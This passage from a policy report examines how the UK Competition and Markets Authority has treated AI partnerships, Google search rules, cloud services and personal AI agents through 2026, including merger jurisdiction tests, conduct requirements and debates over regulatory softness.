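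Google had a much larger financial interest in Anthropic, including shares and loans that could convert into more shares. None of the shares carried votes. Google could consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) also notes that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its supply contracts to avoid depending on one company. Contact between Google and Anthropic was frequent but mostly technical. The CMA found no material influence, so it left open whether they met the 25% test, although it had considered whether they might meet it because Gemini and Claude were two of the leading models.

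Some of Google's rights were in a side letter first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of them only on 18 April 2024, through its inquiry into Amazon. A regulator that relies on public announcements to find deals can easily miss terms like these, which may matter more than the size of the investment.

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, and its cloud business had become Anthropic's main provider. Amazon also had consultation rights. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, it also had a right to be told first of any possible change of control, so that it could make a counteroffer. The CMA said in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that such arrangements could in principle contribute to material influence. It did not decide whether they had done so, because the deal did not meet the size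 tests for a merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million, and the CMA tried several descriptions of the two companies' business and did not find a 25% share under any of them.

The trade body CCIA (2024), whose members include Amazon, had argued that no such share existed, because the CMA had identified more than 300 competitors in foundation models. That figure counted models rather than companies, but the CMA reached the same conclusion about the share after collecting its own data.

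The hybrid test could change the outcome of a similar deal today. Because Anthropic sells its models in the UK, the test would be met if Amazon had the required turnover and a 33% share of some good or service there. The two companies would not need a combined share. The CMA would then have to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, a question it avoided in 2024.

The existing test can apply even when a start-up remains a separate company, as Inflection did. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and paid for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) treats the team, its know-how and the licence together as a business that had passed to Microsoft. The CMA added that hiring a team alone could be enough,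 because AI products quickly become obsolete unless the people who understand them keep developing them.

To test size, the CMA counted UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It estimated that Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of visits, with Inflection adding no more than five percentage points. It included ChatGPT in Microsoft's share because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. This helped the CMA to review the Inflection deal, although Microsoft had acquired its influence over OpenAI too long ago for the CMA to review that.

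The CMA then cleared it. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of visits and struggled to keep users. Its selling point was emotional intelligence, but competitors did not see that as a serious threat and could copy the features if customers came to value them. Inflection's service for businesses was just starting.

### Criticism from both sides

The campaign group Foxglove said the OpenAI decision showed the government had "defanged" the CMA. Its co-director Rosa Curling pointed out that the CMA had spent over a year on the case and dropped it within weeks of a former Amazon executive becoming interim chair. In a post quoted in the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*, Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, replied that the finding did not give the partnership "a clean bill of health". The CMA had to stay within the powers Parliament had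 given it.

The awkward timing is weak evidence that politics decided the case, because the CMA had already found in 2024, under its previous chair, that it could not review the Mistral deal or either Anthropic deal. Bamford's answer is also legally correct, since a case that ends before the CMA reaches the competition questions cannot settle them. But it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about the partnership, because the CMA could not address those questions further under merger control unless Microsoft's control increased.

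Businesses complained that the CMA was investigating deals it had little prospect of reviewing. After the Mistral decision, Camilla de Coverly Veale of the Startup Coalition called that case "a real reach", as Gemmell (2024) reported for Bloomberg. *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers*, from the legal news service MLex, argued that the dependency test was vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any large technology firm's investment in an AI developer, and might discourage such investment.

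The complaint about vagueness is fair. The CMA said what might create dependence but not how much compute or how long a contract would be enough to create it. The complaint about delay fits some cases better than others. The CMA asked Microsoft about Mistral three days after the companies announced their partnership, and finished within three months. The OpenAI inquiry took 15 months, nearly all of it before the CMA formally opened the case. According to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the formal inquiry began on 4 March 2025 and ended the next day. The statutory deadline for a Phase 1 decision runs only from the formal launch, so it did not shorten the wait. Bamford acknowledged that pace matters to investors and blamed the delay on the changing relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI.

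### Reform of the tests

The CMA revised its guidance on jurisdiction in October 2025, and in January 2026 the government went further by consulting on a change to the law. At present the CMA can measure a share of supply by any criterion it thinks appropriate. *Refining our competition regime*, the government's consultation, proposed limiting the CMA to the measures that the law already gives as examples, such as value, price, quantity and capacity. Website visits are not an obvious fit, so under that list the CMA might have had to argue in the Inflection case that they were a measure of quantity.

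The government also proposed a closed list of factors for material influence. This would probably make less difference to AI deals, because the list would still include commercial and financial arrangements. *Refining the UK competition regime*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, concluded that the CMA could still have opened its inquiries into AI partnerships. *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, said the proposals did not go far enough. The CMA supported the "vast majority" of the proposals and warned that more sweeping change could create uncertainty of its own.

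On 13 May 2026, the government announced a Competition Reform Bill that would clarify the tests, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*. By the end of October, the government had not published its response to the consultation.

The CMA's choice of cases has changed faster than the law. Cooley (2026) advised clients in February that the CMA had become less likely to look closely at global mergers with only peripheral effects in the UK. That could exclude many investments in AI laboratories from close review, since the leading laboratories are American and sell worldwide. The CMA still took on some global deals, and at the time was conducting a Phase 2 investigation of Getty Images' planned purchase of Shutterstock. Both are American companies that license pictures to publishers and, increasingly, to AI developers as training data.

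## How the CMA sets rules for search, cloud services and AI agents

Merger control lets the CMA act only when a deal changes who controls a business. Since January 2025 the CMA has also been able to write rules for a powerful firm that has made no deal and broken no law. One such rule, from June 2026, requires Google to let publishers keep their pages out of AI-generated answers. For cloud services, the CMA has so far relied on voluntary steps by Amazon and Microsoft. It is mainly using consumer law to deal with personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user.

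### From investigation to fine

Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can designate a firm as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity, such as general search. It has nine months to investigate the firm's position in that activity, and can designate the firm only if it finds that the firm has both substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance there.

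The firm must also have worldwide turnover above £25 billion or UK turnover above £1 billion. That threshold once excluded every independent AI laboratory, but it may not now, given OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

Designation lasts five years. It is not a finding of wrongdoing and imposes no rules by itself. To impose a conduct requirement, the CMA must consult on it and show that it is proportionate. Each requirement must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and be of a type listed in the Act. If a firm breaches a requirement without a reasonable excuse, the CMA can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and add daily penalties while the breach continues. After a separate investigation, the CMA can also make a "pro-competition intervention", which can include ordering a firm to sell part of its business.

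A conduct requirement can therefore do what the CMA's voluntary principles could not, because it binds a named firm and carries a penalty. But it is slow to take effect. According to the CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services* (2025), the search investigation began on 14 January 2025 and ended with Google's designation on 10 October. The first conduct requirement for search followed in June 2026 and gave Google six months to comply with most of it, so nearly 23 months separate the start of the case from the first binding change. Cardell sits on the five-member committee that oversees the case.

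### Which of Google's AI products count as search

Google handles more than 90% of searches in the UK. Its designation covers AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. The CMA left out the Gemini assistant but said it would keep that decision under review because the market was changing. Macfarlanes' *Key takeaways from the CMA’s first round of SMS designations* reports that Google agreed the two features belonged in the designation because they were "deeply embedded within the Search infrastructure".

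The boundary reflects how Google builds its products more than how people use them. Someone can ask AI Mode or Gemini the same question and get a similar answer, but only AI Mode is part of the designated activity. If people move from AI Mode to Gemini, some of the rules for search will cover less of what they do.

The publisher requirement partly avoids this problem because it applies to pages that Google collects for search, wherever Google's generative AI uses them. It therefore also restricts what Google can use in Gemini.

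### Publishers' control over their pages

Google uses a crawler, a program that reads web pages, to build its search index, and it could use the same pages in AI Overviews. A newspaper that blocked the crawler would disappear from search results, so it had no practical way to stay in search while keeping its pages out of AI Overviews. Google already let publishers opt out of having their pages used to train models outside search, but this opt-out did not cover the AI features within search.

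The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, makes Google separate the two. Publishers can withhold their pages from training, including fine-tuning, and from "grounding", in which a model looks up pages while it composes an answer. For grounding in search, they can withhold a whole directory or a single page. Google may not demote a publisher in ordinary results for opting out, or retaliate against it in other countries. When Google uses a publisher's content in AI search, it must take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach it. It must also explain how it uses the content and give publishers figures on how people engage with it.

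The CMA both tightened and loosened the rule after consultation. Publishers warned that Google could fine-tune its models on pages that they had withheld from grounding, and the CMA closed that gap. After Google objected, the CMA dropped the requirement to publish measures of how factually accurate its answers were, partly because rivals would not have to publish figures for comparison. The CMA also decided not to require an independent audit at the start.

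Many respondents, including the BBC, the Guardian's owner and the internet company Cloudflare, wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA accepted that this would be about as effective as publisher controls but considered the controls more proportionate. It pointed out that somebody would still have to check what Google did with the pages it collected. But separate crawlers would let a publisher see on its own servers which one had visited, and block it. With controls inside Google's systems, the publisher has to trust Google's compliance reports and the CMA's checks on them.

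Cardell said publishers needed "appropriate bargaining power", but the rule does not require Google to pay them. Their leverage depends on what Google loses when they opt out. A newspaper that opts out gives up its links in AI answers, and Google may be able to base the same answer on a rival's report. A publisher with material nobody else has holds more leverage. The CMA said the rule's benefits could be very large but were hard to state precisely. It will look for payment deals between Google and publishers as one sign that the rule is working, and has not ruled out further measures to secure "a fair exchange of value".

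Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to add the page-level controls. In March 2026, after the CMA had published its proposal but before it issued the order, Google announced that it was developing an opt-out for AI search features.

The CMA imposed a second rule, the *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), on 17 June. Google must rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features, and give notice of important changes. The CMA imposed a third rule, on data portability, the same day.

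### Choice screens and AI assistants

A choice screen asks people which search service they want as their default. On 23 September the CMA (2026) proposed that Google show one when a person first uses an Android phone or opens the Chrome browser, and prompt them again every year. The screen would have 12 places, according to *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026). Chrome users on desktop computers and Apple's mobile devices could not skip it, and they would get at least a week to try a service.

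The proposal would admit AI assistants that met certain criteria, including technical and security requirements. Any service on the screen would also have to attribute publishers' content fairly. Cardell described the change as "future-proofing the options available to people in the UK". But Koopman (2026), in *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans*, reported that even ChatGPT had no guaranteed place. The CMA first had to set the eligibility criteria, and each assistant would then have to meet them.

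Those criteria may matter more than the number of places. If they are too strict, they will exclude the services that people have begun to use instead of Google, but if they are too loose, someone who only wants to find a website may end up with a default that is bad at finding one.

If the plan means the CMA now accepts that an assistant can serve as someone's search service, its reason for leaving Gemini out of the designation becomes weaker. Google could reply that competition from assistants makes its own power in search less entrenched. Both points follow from the same evidence, and the CMA will have to deal with them if it reviews what the designation covers.

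Google objected that the original proposals, taken together, would tire and irritate users. It offered redesigned screens during device set-up, a single setting for changing the default on Android, and a tool that would let rival services ask users to switch. By contrast, KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, argued that the January package would do little to open up distribution or give rivals the data they need, and would leave Google's payments for default positions in place. Leaving out the payments is a serious gap, because a screen in Chrome does nothing for an iPhone owner who searches in Safari, where Google pays to be the default.

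The CMA published the responses on 26 October, according to its *Google's general search services* (2026). It had not announced a decision by early December but expected to make one by the end of the year.

### Cloud services

The CMA began a market investigation into cloud services in October 2023 and published its final decision on 31 July 2025. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each had about 30% to 40% of the market, according to TVBEurope's *UK Competition and Markets Authority calls for increased competition in cloud market*. Together they received up to 70% of customers' spending in a market worth £10.5 billion, according to City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance*. The CMA found that customers had trouble leaving a provider because providers charged "egress fees" to move data out and their systems did not work well together. It also found that Microsoft's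 licensing of its business software reduced competition from other cloud providers.

Some providers told the CMA that AI was changing how they competed. In response, the CMA examined the rental of AI chips and customers' purchases of AI services through the cloud, according to its *Summary of final decision*. It still concluded that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power.

The 70% figure, however, covers cloud spending in general and does not measure who supplies compute for training foundation models. Google supplies Anthropic, for example, and Oracle is a partner in OpenAI's Stargate venture. The findings are more relevant to businesses that use AI. A company that stores its records in Amazon's cloud may find it expensive to use an AI service that runs in another provider's cloud.

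The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the authority prioritise investigating Amazon and Microsoft for strategic market status, although the inquiry could have imposed remedies itself. On 31 March 2026 the CMA board decided instead that the two companies would take steps to reduce egress fees and make their clouds work together better, and that it would review progress after six months. Cardell's former law firm, Slaughter and May, noted in its *Competition Regulatory Newsletter* (2026) that these steps were not binding. Amazon's promised help with technical obstacles was also at its own discretion, according to The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*.

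The CMA's board opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Word, Excel, Teams and increasingly Copilot. More than one million UK businesses and public bodies use these products (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). On 16 October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. Designation would let the CMA tackle the licensing problem and make it easier for customers to use other companies' AI tools with Microsoft's software. The proposal is the closest the CMA has come to acting on its 2024 warning about firms that use existing products to favour their own AI. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027 (CMA, 2026, *Proposed decision*).

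No such case is open against Amazon. The CMA said in October that the companies could do more to improve choice (*Business software and cloud services*, 2026). On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about the systems that control who has access to what, and about Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines.

There is a reasonable case for this approach, because an investigation can take nine months and the CMA would then have to consult on each rule, while companies can cut a fee at once. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* adds that cloud computing has several large suppliers rather than a monopoly. But the CMA cannot fine anyone for abandoning a voluntary step. It can only threaten to open the investigation it has already put off once. Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, said such arrangements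 "will not provide real impact", according to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. Civo competes with Microsoft and Amazon and would gain from tougher rules, but Boost was right that the arrangements lack the force of a conduct requirement.

### AI agents and consumer law

Consumer law applies to every business, so the CMA can enforce it without proving market power. Since April 2025 the CMA has also been able to decide whether a business has broken the main consumer protection rules, and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover, without going to court first.

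In 2026 the CMA published guidance on how this law applies to AI agents. Its main point is that the existing rules apply in full. Emma Cochrane, who runs the CMA's consumer protection work, writes in *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) that a business that provides or uses AI remains accountable to its customers.

On 24 November Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. The CMA (2026) said in a statement the same day that suppliers must tell people about an agent's risks and limits when they sign up, and give them the right information while they use it. People must be able to control easily what the agent can see and how much it can do without asking. The contract must match the marketing and must not contain unexpected terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

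Meta had told the CMA about its plans several weeks earlier and changed its terms after discussions with the authority. The CMA said the changes made the terms fairer but did not publish a comparison. The discussions were continuing, and the CMA had not approved the product.

The statement deals only with consumer protection, although agents also raise a competition problem. An agent that learns its user's habits and buys things for them becomes harder to leave, as the CMA warned about assistants in 2023. It can also steer business towards the companies its supplier prefers. Consumer law can require the supplier to be honest about this, but does not generally require it to let a rival's agent work on the same terms.

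An agent's actions can also fall under more than one regulator. One that books a holiday may read private messages, make a payment and accept a contract. The CMA deals with such overlaps through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which it set up in 2020 with Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the data protection authority, now called the Information Commission. The Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum has no powers of its own. It has studied how regulators can audit algorithms, and in 2024 it began a one-year trial of a service where businesses could get joint answers to questions that concerned more than one regulator. On 16 November 2026, eight days before the launch of Muse, it published a letter to ministers on the responsible development of personal agents. The four regulators are now also collecting people's reports of problems with agents.

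Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its 365 subscriptions for individuals and families and raised the price in January 2025. *CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing Disclosure* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that the CMA opened a consumer investigation in July 2026 into whether Microsoft misled subscribers about the changes. The case does not examine whether Copilot works well or whether including it shuts out rival assistants. The CMA's separate investigation into business software is better suited to the question about rivals, but it covers business customers.

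### Growth, investment and a new chair

The complaint that the CMA deters investment predates its AI cases. In April 2023 it blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the decision had damaged confidence in the UK as a place for technology businesses. The CMA approved a restructured deal that October. The broader argument is that investors back start-ups partly in the hope of selling them to a large company, so the risk of a blocked sale makes start-ups less attractive. Long inquiries burden companies even when they end in approval or, like the one into Microsoft and OpenAI, without a review.

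This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the investments that companies decided not to make. Microsoft's own conduct offers little support for it. In November 2023, seven months after the decision Smith criticised, the company announced £2.5 billion of investment in UK data centres and skills, though it might have invested more under a different regulator.

The government took the complaint seriously. In January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, initially as interim chair. The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Bokkerink had made way for someone who shared the government's strategic direction. In May 2025 the government published a new strategic steer, a statement of priorities for the CMA to take into account. In it, the government asked the CMA to put growth and investment first, to use its digital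 markets powers flexibly and proportionately, and to avoid duplicating the work of authorities abroad.

Cardell had already begun to move in this direction before Gurr arrived. In a November 2024 speech on how the CMA could support growth, she promised to review its approach to merger remedies. In February 2025 the CMA set itself shorter targets for mergers, including 25 working days to clear a simple case, down from 35. In March she added a "roadmap" to digital markets investigations, showing which measures the CMA would consider first if it designated a firm. She organised the changes under the CMA's "4Ps", which its *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) lists as proportionality, pace, predictability and process.

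### The charge that the CMA is too soft

Other critics think the CMA has conceded too much. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* asks whether the authority is underusing its new powers. When the cloud investigation ended, the campaign group Balanced Economy complained of a lack of urgency, in *Cloud giants are found to be harming UK competition*. The chair of that investigation later quit, citing the "slow pace", according to a headline in The Stack.

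The Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left think tank, put most of the blame on ministers. IPPR's *Bottleneck Britain*, published in August 2026, calls the 2024 Act a flexible and robust tool that lacks the support of senior politicians. It recommends a new steer stating that fast and bold enforcement is good for growth. It argues that ministers should prioritise making it easier for competitors to enter markets, even if that attracts less investment from incumbents. This answers the investment argument, because a dominant firm's spending on data centres does not help a start-up that cannot reach customers.

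Cardell replies that the CMA should choose whichever method gets results soonest. When the board decided on cloud services, she said it was using the regime "in a flexible, pragmatic way" and was "getting ahead of emerging issues too". The search case supports her better than the cloud case. The CMA designated Google nine months after Gurr's appointment and five months after the new steer, and later imposed binding rules that Google had partly opposed. In cloud services, it set aside a recommendation from its own inquiry, and by October it was saying that the voluntary steps did not go far enough.

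The change in method is documented, but the reasons for it are harder to establish. Gurr used to work at Amazon, but he took no part in the decision to leave Amazon out, and he had told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee in writing how he would handle such conflicts. His withdrawal does not settle IPPR's broader complaint, because the government addressed its steer to the whole authority.
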